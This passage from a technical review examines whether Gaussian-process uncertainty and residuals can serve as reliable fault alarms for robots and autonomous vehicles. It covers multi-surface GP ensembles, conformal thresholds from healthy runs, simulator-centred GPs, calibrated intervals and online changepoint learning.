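Huang and colleagues came close to testing this on hardware. They fitted their car with different tyres and kept the physics model from the old ones, but retrained the GP on data from the new tyres before the test. Their controller completed its ten laps, while a simpler one without a GP hit the wall at the highest speed. Running the old GP on the new tyres and recording its variance and residuals would have shown directly which signal responds to a change in grip.

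### Keeping a GP for each road surface

Training on several surfaces doesn't fully solve the problem if the GP's inputs don't identify the surface. Nagy, Amine and colleagues (2023) simulated a full-sized car at several levels of friction in *Ensemble Gaussian Processes for Adaptive Autonomous Driving on Multi-friction Surfaces*. A GP trained at one friction level predicted poorly at another. A single GP trained on two levels did better than the worse of the two GPs trained on one level each, but much worse than the better one.

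They therefore kept a separate GP for each surface and combined the predictions in a weighted mixture. They chose the weights that would have best predicted the car's motion over the last 11 time steps, with a small penalty for changing the weights too quickly. In effect, this method detects the surface from recent prediction errors and doesn't need the posterior variance to do so.

In one simulation, the track had sections with friction coefficients of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1. With a single GP trained on high friction, the car failed after 40 metres on a slippery section. With one trained on low friction, it failed after 240 metres on a surface with more grip. The car with the combined model completed the lap.

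Another of their simulations supports the third row of the icy-road table. The weights responded immediately when the friction changed in the middle of a turn, but took much longer to respond when it changed on a straight, because the car was doing little that depended on grip.

The combined model's variance needs more caution. Nagy and colleagues compute it as

$$\sigma^2=\sum_n w_n^2\,\sigma_n^2,$$

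where $w_n$ is the weight of the $n$th GP and $\sigma_n$ its standard deviation. The formula contains no term for disagreement between the GPs. Suppose that, in the bend above, a GP for dry roads predicts a yaw rate of 0.28 and one for ice predicts 0.10, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. If both have a weight of one half, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.014, which is smaller than that of either GP. If the equal weights mean that the car doesn't know which surface it is on, the standard deviation should be about 0.09. The formula is reasonable for a road whose true behaviour is an average of the two, but it would be badly overconfident at the edge of an icy patch. Nagy and colleagues don't yet use the variance to limit the car's plans and leave this to future work.

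The weights must also be between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so the method can represent only surfaces that lie between those in its library. If the most slippery surface in the library had a friction coefficient of 0.5, the best fit on ice would give that surface's GP all the weight. The residual would still be large, which again suggests that no known surface fits.

A car can identify a surface from prediction errors only after reaching it. The terrain map of D'Souza and colleagues can help earlier, at least on a route that the car drives repeatedly. The map is a neural network trained on previous runs. Where it has little earlier data, the method gives more weight to new measurements, so it can adapt after fresh snowfall, for example. A car with such a map could slow down before a bend that was icy on its last lap, whereas neither a variance alarm nor a residual alarm would give it that advance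 warning. So far, D'Souza and colleagues have shown this only in simulation.

The posterior variance is more clearly useful for choosing which training data to collect. Floch, Péni and Tóth (2025), in *Gaussian-Process-based Adaptive Tracking Control with Dynamic Active Learning for Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, use the GP's posterior to plan manoeuvres that will provide informative training data. They tested their controller on a 1:10-scale car. Ordinary active learning assumes that one can measure the function at any chosen input. A car cannot be placed in the middle of a fast turn, so their method plans a whole trajectory that leads there. The variance rises during an unfamiliar swerve, which is an advantage for this purpose.

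Their GP also keeps learning while the car drives. This suits a controller but complicates monitoring, because the residual on a new surface shrinks as the GP adapts, and the residual from a developing fault could shrink in the same way. Floch and colleagues warn that adapting too fast can also make the GP forget what it learned before.

### Camera images

Detecting ice from a camera image would give an earlier warning than waiting for the car to slide. But a GP for images usually needs neural network features, which brings back the risk of feature collapse.

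In their 2022 paper *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels and colleagues compared methods that estimate uncertainty in a single pass through a network. One was SNGP, whose last layer is an approximate GP. They tested the methods on image classification and on semantic segmentation, which labels each pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The methods were good at recognising data from outside the training distribution. But they were poorly calibrated when conditions shifted gradually, so their uncertainty did not reliably indicate how often the network was wrong.

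These two findings are compatible. Suppose a network mislabels 5 per cent of pixels by day and 40 per cent at night, while its average uncertainty rises only from 0.10 to 0.12. If uncertainty varies little between images of the same kind, it separates day from night almost perfectly but greatly understates the increase in errors. It can also overstate the increase, if the network labels night images accurately but assigns them high uncertainty.

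### From a simulated car to a physical one

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared a small physical car with its digital twin, a simulated copy, in their 2022 paper *Mind the Gap!* Neural networks steered both cars from camera images. The physical car provided no measurement of how well it was driving, so the researchers estimated this from its camera images. They then tested both cars with corrupted images and with images deliberately altered to mislead the networks.

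Only some failures carried over from the twin to the physical car, even though the twin was a faithful copy. For some kinds of test, the network's uncertainty in the simulator helped predict what would happen on the physical car. This is encouraging for the idea that uncertainty measured in simulation is related to real failures. But the uncertainty did not come from a GP, and using it to choose which tests to repeat on hardware is easier than using it as an alarm with a fixed threshold.

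Part of the gap comes from how the simulated images look. *Model vs System Level Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, a later replication study by the same researchers, used a neural network to make simulated images look more like real ones. The steering network's predictions on these translated images were close to its predictions on real data. Such translation may also help an image-based monitor, but it cannot correct errors in how the simulator models the tyres.

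Failure prediction has worked well within a simulator. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Grewal, Tonella and Stocco compared an ensemble of steering networks with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off. Both methods often gave a warning several seconds before the simulated car left the road, and the ensemble detected most failures without false alarms.

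The same may not hold for a GP. Ensemble members may disagree precisely when the steering decision is difficult, and a GP's variance doesn't measure that difficulty. The results of Grewal and colleagues also come from a single simulator, so they don't show how many false alarms the same threshold would cause on a physical car.

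## Can data from the real machine restore a reliable alarm?

Recordings from the real machine can fix many of the alarm problems that transfer causes, but the amount of data needed depends on the problem. A few dozen healthy runs are enough to set a threshold with a roughly known false-alarm rate. If faults no longer score higher than healthy operation, a new threshold won't help, and the engineer has to refit the model or change how it computes uncertainty. The model can also keep learning while the machine runs, but then it may learn to treat a lasting fault as normal.

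### Setting the threshold on healthy runs

The easiest remedy is to keep the GP unchanged and pick a new alarm threshold from healthy runs on the real machine. Conformal prediction can set this threshold without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution or that the model is good.

The engineer records $n$ healthy episodes and notes the highest score that the alarm signal reached in each. The next healthy episode will have a highest score too. If nothing sets that episode apart from the others, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$, so the chance that it exceeds all the earlier ones is at most

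$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

A threshold at the highest calibration score therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent per episode with 19 healthy episodes, and at most 0.5 per cent with 199. With more episodes than the minimum needed for a rate $\alpha$, the engineer can lower the threshold to the $k$th smallest score, where $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, and keep the same rate. For 99 episodes and a rate of 5 per cent, that is the fifth-highest score, which depends less on one odd run.

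Calibration data has to be counted in episodes, because neighbouring time steps are similar and even thousands of them may contain little independent information. RAPT's three one-minute calibration runs count as three episodes, which can guarantee a false-alarm rate of only 25 per cent, so the detector relied on its extra margin for any lower rate.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the engineer might have recorded. If the 19 episodes are unusually calm, the threshold will be too low. The true false-alarm rate exceeds 10 per cent whenever none of the 19 episodes falls in the worst tenth of healthy operation, and the probability of that is $0.9^{19}$, or about 14 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at most 5 per cent, the engineer needs 59 episodes. For a rate of at most 0.5 per cent, the engineer needs 598. If each episode lasts ten minutes,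 19 episodes take about three hours and 598 take about 100.

Setting a new threshold or multiplying every variance by the same factor doesn't change which cases score higher than others, however many runs the engineer records. In the earlier one-point GP, the only training point, at 0, came from the simulator. The real sensor's offset puts healthy readings between 0.5 and 0.7, where the posterior variance is 0.23 to 0.39. If a faulty sensor sticks at 0, its reading matches the training input, so the variance drops to 0.01 and the AUROC for this fault is 0. Any threshold that avoids flagging the healthy readings also misses the fault. Reversing the alarm, so that it fires on low variance, would catch the stuck sensor but miss the earlier faults at 1.2 to 1.5.

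Separate thresholds for each sensor, like RAPT's, are a partial solution because they change how episodes rank, but they can't be applied to an alarm based on a single posterior variance.

### When the calibration runs stop being representative

The calculation assumes that the calibration episodes and the new episode are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change the joint probability of their scores. This assumption is weaker than independence, but a working machine can easily violate it, for example if the gearbox was cold during calibration, the floor has changed, or the robot has had six months of wear since.

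Even a change in episode length affects the false-alarm rate. Suppose an engineer sets the alarm threshold at the highest score from 19 one-minute runs and then lets the robot work for ten minutes. If all 29 minutes are exchangeable, the highest score has a 10/29 chance of falling in the ten new minutes, so the false-alarm rate for the longer run is 34 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a one-minute run.

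Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a known input shift by weighting each calibration episode according to how much more common that kind of episode is in deployment. If 90 of 100 calibration runs took place on concrete and 10 on gravel, but half of the robot's future runs will be on gravel, each gravel run gets a weight of 5 and each concrete run about 0.56. This reduces precision, because the 100 weighted runs are worth only about 36 unweighted ones. The method also assumes that gravel runs will produce the same scores in future as they did during calibration, so it cannot correct for a dynamics shift. Giving recent runs more weight can track slow wear, but the guarantee weakens as the older runs differ more from the current ones, and the engineer usually doesn't know how much they differ.

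Adaptive versions drop the assumption about the data and adjust the threshold $q$ after every episode:

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(a_t-\alpha).$$

Here $a_t$ is 1 if the alarm fired in episode $t$ and 0 if it didn't, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Adding up the adjustments over $T$ episodes shows that the share of episodes with an alarm differs from $\alpha$ by exactly $(q_{T+1}-q_1)/(\eta T)$. If the scores are bounded, the threshold stays bounded too, so this difference shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, no matter how the machine drifts.

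But the rule holds the rate of *all* alarms, including correct ones, at $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\eta=0.1$, every alarm raises the threshold by 0.095. If the threshold starts at 3 and a lasting fault scores 6 in every episode, the alarm fires 32 times and then stops. To avoid this, someone has to inspect the machine after each alarm and let only healthy episodes change the threshold. A single calibration session is therefore not enough for an adaptive threshold, which needs a steady supply of checked real runs.

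### A GP centred on the simulator

To restore a lost ordering, the engineer can refit the GP with real data. Pooling those data with the simulator's is the obvious way to do so, but a better one is to use the simulator as the GP's mean function, as Lee, Srinivasa and Mason (2017), in *GP-ILQG*, do for robot control. The GP then learns only the difference between the simulator's predictions and the real outcomes. With $s(x)$ as the simulator's prediction, $X$ as the real training inputs and $y$ as the real outputs, the posterior mean becomes

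$$m(x_*)=s(x_*)+k_*^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\big(y-s(X)\big).$$

The formula for the posterior variance stays the same and doesn't contain $s$. Its kernel values now involve only real inputs, so the variance measures distance from the real data. Lee and colleagues explain that the model corrects the simulator near real observations and relies on the simulator elsewhere, with a larger variance.

The stuck sensor shows why this is better than pooling. Suppose the engineer records one healthy real reading, at 0.6.

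| Inputs in the GP's training data | Variance, healthy readings (0.5 to 0.7) | Variance, sensor stuck at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated reading at 0 | 0.23 to 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Both readings | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Real reading at 0.6 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.31 |

In the pooled GP, the simulated reading still lowers the variance at an input that a healthy machine never produces. When only real data reduce the variance, a single real reading is enough to make the variance higher at the fault than in healthy operation.

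The correction's prior variance is a new weak point because it has to match the size of the simulator's error. Suppose an engineer records an arm only at low speed, where the simulator's torque is off by about 0.1 N m, and fits a prior standard deviation of 0.1 N m. At high speed the simulator leaves out some friction and is off by 0.7 N m. If the measurement noise is also 0.1 N m, the predictive standard deviation far from the data is 0.14 N m, and a healthy fast movement is about five standard deviations from the prediction. A prior standard deviation of 0.7 N m would reduce this to about one, but then a fault that adds another 1.4 N m in the same direction does not trigger an alarm set at three standard deviations. The engineer cannot tell from the low-speed recordings which of the two values to use.

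One way to rely less on the prior variance is to improve the simulator's parameters. Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2017), in *Using Parameterized Black-Box Priors to Scale Up Model-Based Policy Search for Robotics*, fit parameters such as masses or link lengths together with the GP's kernel. For each candidate set of parameters, their method finds the best kernel hyperparameters and measures how well the combination fits the real data. A corrected mass improves the prediction in every posture, including those without real data, while a GP correction helps only near the recorded data. With this method, a physical six-legged robot with 48 state variables and 18 action variables learned new gaits after 16 to 30 seconds of interaction.

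They also applied it to a damaged robot, aiming to get the robot walking again. Fitting the model to such a robot is useful for a controller but dangerous for a monitor, because a model flexible enough to explain a damaged leg will predict the robot's movements and produce small residuals. The engineer should therefore fit the parameters only to runs known to be healthy. A later refit could still help a mechanic find the damage, since a sudden change in one leg's estimated length would point to that leg.

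### Simulators of different quality

A multi-fidelity GP is a relative of this approach for simulators that are too slow to run at every time step. The basic version models the real function as a scaled copy of the simulated one plus a correction:

$$f_{\text{real}}(x)=\rho\,f_{\text{sim}}(x)+\delta(x).$$

$f_{\text{sim}}$ and $\delta$ each have their own GP, and the factor $\rho$ is estimated from the data. If the engineer has run the simulator densely enough to make the uncertainty about $f_{\text{sim}}$ negligible, the remaining variance comes from $\delta$, which only real data can reduce. The model therefore needs real data in the same places as before. Less real data is enough if the simulator has the right shape but the wrong scale, because a few measurements then determine $\rho$ for the whole input range.

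Suryan, Gondhalekar and Tokekar (2017), in *Multi-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use GP variance to decide when a robot should practise in simulation and when on hardware. The robot starts in the crudest simulator. When the summed uncertainty of its recent steps falls below one threshold, it moves up to the next simulator or to the real world. Before each action at the higher level, the algorithm sends the robot back down a level if the uncertainty for the current state and action is above another threshold.

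In this scheme, high variance means that the robot should first gather more data in the simulator one level below, which is a sound use of the signal. Low variance means only that the robot has practised enough in that simulator. In the version that learns a separate model of each level, the variance stays low even if that simulator is badly wrong.

### Correcting the simulator itself

Some detectors, such as PolicyGuard, which trains on 20,000 episodes, need far more data than anyone could record on hardware. An engineer might instead use a small set of real recordings to correct the simulator, then generate the training episodes in the corrected simulator. Garancini (2025) adds such a correction at every time step in *Closing the Reality Gap by Estimating Dynamic Residuals with Gaussian Processes*, a master's thesis at Polytechnique Montréal, but does so to train better control policies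 rather than detectors.

The first test was run entirely in simulation. It used two cart-pole simulators, in which a cart balances a pole. One had no friction, and the other had strong friction and stood in for the real world. Garancini fitted the correction to 250 data points from 20 episodes. The maximum score was 500.

| Where the policy trained | Average score with friction |
|---|---|
| Simulator without friction | 145 |
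| Same simulator with randomised parameters | 253 |
| Corrected simulator, mean correction | 449 |
| Corrected simulator, randomly sampled correction | 498 |
| Simulator with friction | 496 |

Randomising the parameters helped less because no choice of masses and lengths makes a frictionless model behave as if it had friction. Sampling the correction from the GP's distribution worked better than using its mean, probably because sampling added noise where the correction was uncertain and the policy learned to handle that noise.

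The second test used a real Limo, a small four-wheeled robot that steers like a car. Its simple simulator wrongly allowed it to turn on the spot, and a policy trained there often failed when the robot started facing away from the goal. Garancini collected five minutes of data by driving the robot with 100 combinations of speed and turning rate for three seconds each. A policy trained in the corrected simulator then reached the goal from every starting direction tested.

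The GP's uncertainty was much less convincing than the policy. On the Limo, the mean correction to the forward speed had an error of 13.6 per cent of the range, and randomly sampled corrections had an error of 13.7 per cent. Sampling adds the variance to the squared error, as in Marco and colleagues' score, so the GP's standard deviation must have been only about 2 per cent of the range, several times smaller than the typical error. In the cart-pole test, the error was smaller than the uncertainty, at 1.7 per cent compared with a standard deviation of about 4 per cent. Both standard deviations are rough estimates, because the published errors are rounded averages. Garancini attributes the small difference between the two Limo figures to the GP's small variances, and explains that the robot had not always settled into a steady movement within three seconds. An error like that repeats in every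 recording, so the GP's uncertainty does not reflect it.

A residual alarm built on this GP would have fired constantly on a healthy Limo, even though the policy drove well. After correcting the simulator, the engineer would have to calibrate the alarm on separate real runs.

Garancini also warns that GPs extrapolate poorly, so the recordings have to cover the whole input range. Recording every combination of two commands at ten levels each took five minutes. At the same rate, ten inputs would take about 950 years. Real machines visit only a small part of such a grid, but engineers have to know that part in advance, and faults tend to push the machine outside it.

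Even with full coverage, the posterior variance would still miss a later dynamics shift, such as a weakening motor. The residual improves most. It no longer contains the simulator's error, so it can reveal smaller faults.

### Replacing the posterior variance

Instead of looking for better data to feed the variance formula, an engineer can change the uncertainty itself. Capone, Hirche and Pleiss (2023), in *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes*, keep the GP's mean but discard its posterior variance. They compute the upper and lower limits of each interval as

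$$m(x)+\beta\,\tilde\sigma(x),$$

where $\tilde\sigma$ comes from the usual variance formula with *different* hyperparameters. They choose these and the factor $\beta$ on held-out data, so that the right share of measurements falls below each limit and the limits lie as close to the mean as possible.

Their theorem states that, for new data from the same distribution, the share of measurements below each limit is within $1/(N+1)$ of the intended share, where $N$ is the number of held-out measurements. With 199 held-out measurements, between 97 and 98 per cent of new measurements should fall below a 97.5 per cent limit. The usual argument for this kind of guarantee requires the scoring rule to be fixed before the held-out data are used, but this method also uses those data to choose the hyperparameters. With few real runs, it would be safer to keep some aside for a final check.

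In tests on seven public data sets, the method's intervals were about as well calibrated as those from rescaling the GP's standard deviation. The rescaled 95 per cent intervals were 1.8 to 3 times as wide as the method's, and the ordinary GP's were 2.6 to 18 times as wide. Narrower intervals are an advantage for a residual alarm. On the largest data set, however, the method had by far the worst average log score, which suggests it gave some measurements much too little probability. A monitor would raise false alarms with very high scores on those measurements.

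Unlike a new threshold, new hyperparameters can change how cases rank. But the method chooses them to make the intervals narrow, not to separate faults from healthy operation. Capone and colleagues show that, far from the training data, their intervals widen less than an ordinary GP's. This makes a residual alarm more sensitive in unfamiliar states, but it also reduces the difference in variance between familiar and unfamiliar states, which is the only signal a variance alarm uses.

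The guarantee holds on average over all inputs, so intervals with 95 per cent coverage overall might cover 99 per cent of slow movements and 80 per cent of fast ones. In most of the tests, Capone and colleagues used 60 per cent of the data to train the GP and 20 per cent to calibrate it. Their calibration repeatedly inverts the kernel matrix, which is slow for large data sets unless they use a subset of the data or a sparse GP.

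### Keeping more than one explanation

A Gaussian interval around a single function describes some machines badly, even after rescaling. In the earlier braking example, a car slowed at 8 m/s² on dry asphalt and 2 m/s² on snow, the GP predicted 5, and a brake fault that also produced 5 went unnoticed. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, 2026) addresses this kind of mismatch by changing what the posterior optimises.

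An ordinary GP posterior is the distribution $Q$ over functions that minimises

$$-\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\big[\log p(y_i\mid f)\big]+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\text{prior}),$$

where $p(y_i\mid f)$ is the probability density of measurement $i$ under the function $f$, and the last term penalises distance from the prior. Lau and colleagues move the logarithm outside the average:

$$-\sum_i \log\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\big[p(y_i\mid f)\big]+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\text{prior}).$$

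The first version scores each function separately, while the second scores the combined prediction. The table shows the difference for a dry stop at 8 m/s² with a noise standard deviation of 0.3. Penalties are relative to a perfect prediction and ignore the prior.

| Distribution over functions | Ordinary penalty | New penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on a function that predicts 5 | 50 | 50 |
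| Half on one that predicts 8, half on one that predicts 2 | 100 | 0.7 |

The ordinary posterior gives more weight to the compromise, because the function for snow predicts dry stops very badly. The new posterior gives more weight to keeping both functions, since one of them fits each stop. It would assign almost no probability to a deceleration of 5 m/s², so a monitor could catch the fault. The monitor would have to check the probability density, because the standard deviation of the combined prediction is still about 3 m/s².

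Lau and colleagues tested the method on the San Jose freeway network by predicting traffic at sensors left out of the training data. In geometric mean, the method gave the actual measurements about 14 per cent more probability density than an ordinary GP did with 200 training sensors, and about 25 per cent more with 275. The two models' mean predictions were almost identical, so the gain came from better uncertainty estimates. On 16 public regression data sets, the new posterior was better on most and about equal on two where the ordinary GP already suited the data.

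The method takes more computation because it replaces a closed-form formula with repeated sampling. It also needs held-out data to set the noise variance. If the engineer fitted the model and the noise variance on the same data, the model could pass through every training point and the noise variance would shrink to zero.

When Lau and colleagues added a block of outliers to synthetic training data, the new posterior treated them as one possible scenario. If a faulty run slips into the real recordings, the model may likewise treat the fault as legitimate behavior, which is a further risk for a monitor. All the tests also used training and test data from the same source, so they did not cover new conditions, such as ice when the posterior has functions only for dry asphalt and snow.

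### Learning during operation

A GP that keeps learning on the machine can adapt to wear, temperature changes and new payloads without repeated calibration, but it can also learn to treat a fault as normal. In the simplest case, the model estimates one number, a constant offset in the robot's response. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and after 100 steps without a fault, the model estimates the offset as zero with little uncertainty. A fault then permanently shifts the offset to 0.5.

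The first faulty step has a standardised residual of 5. The model averages the new measurements with the old ones, so its estimate moves towards 0.5 and the residual shrinks. After 67 faulty steps, or 1.3 seconds on a robot running at 50 Hz, the residual is below 3, and from then on the fault falls within the model's predicted range.

*ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025), a changepoint method for handling abrupt changes, first trains a neural network on recorded data to turn states and actions into features. On the robot, it freezes this network and updates only a linear layer on top, using Bayesian regression. This amounts to a GP with a simple deep kernel, and its posterior variance has the usual meaning for a GP.

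At each step, their method compares how well the new measurement fits two hypotheses, that the dynamics are unchanged and that they have just changed. Under the second, it multiplies the old posterior's variance by $1/\beta^2$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so that old data count for less. Because a single odd measurement could be noise, the method keeps several possible histories of changes and weights them by how well they fit the data.

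In the one-number example, $\beta$ is 0.05 and the prior probability of a change is 1 per cent per step. After the first faulty measurement, the probability of a change rises to 99 per cent. The table compares plain updating with a model that assumes this change has happened.

| Faulty steps learned | Residual, plain updating | Residual, with changepoint | Posterior variance, plain updating | Posterior variance, with changepoint |
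|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0080 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |

The changepoint model adapts to the fault almost at once, as a controller needs, but this leaves a residual alarm only one step to detect the fault. The posterior variance rises after this dynamics shift, whereas a fixed GP's variance would never rise at a familiar input. However, it rises only because a large residual made a change likely, and it is back at its old level after 100 steps. The best alarm in such a system is probably the changepoint probability itself, with a rule that keeps the alarm on until someone has inspected the machine.

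Yadav and colleagues built ARCADE for control and didn't test it as an alarm. On a simulated cart-pole, they pushed the cart and reduced the masses by 10 per cent at known times. The average cumulative prediction error was 5.8, compared with 10.3 without the changepoint mechanism and 12.5 for a GP baseline. In the run they plot, the detected changes match the true times closely, and the uncertainty rises after each one and then decays. They don't report how often the method missed a change or detected one that hadn't happened, and both rates are needed to judge it as an alarm.

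They also tested it on a real quadrotor. After training on nine minutes of flight with payloads of 10, 100 and 200 g, the models had to predict flights with 75, 125 and 175 g while updating online.

| Model | Cumulative prediction error |
|---|---|
| ARCADE | 5103 |
| Proto-MPC | 5152 |
| Neural network with updated last layer | 6367 |
| GP | 6804 |
| Fitted physics model | 9863 |

ARCADE's error was 25 per cent lower than the GP's but only 1 per cent lower than Proto-MPC's, an earlier adaptive method. Each payload stayed the same throughout a flight, so these figures show that the model adapts to a new load but don't test whether it detects a change. In separate flights the quadrotor released a swinging payload in mid-air, and Yadav and colleagues report that it followed its path more accurately with ARCADE than with the other methods. Releasing a payload on command is normal operation,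 but it would produce a changepoint just as losing a piece of a propeller would, and the model has no information about which is a fault.

Slow faults are even harder to detect, because the change at each step is too small to stand out. If a model averages over roughly the last 100 steps and the offset grows by 0.001 per step, the estimate lags by about 0.1 and the residual levels off near one standard deviation of the noise. After 1,000 steps the offset is ten times that standard deviation, but a three-standard-deviation rule still rarely triggers.

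An engineer can avoid this by running two models, one that keeps learning for the controller and a frozen copy for the monitor. The gap between their predictions shows how much the machine has changed since its last inspection, and it keeps growing as long as the fault does. Normal wear also widens the gap, so the frozen copy has to be updated with new recordings of the healthy machine after each inspection, and someone has to judge whether the machine was healthy when they were made.
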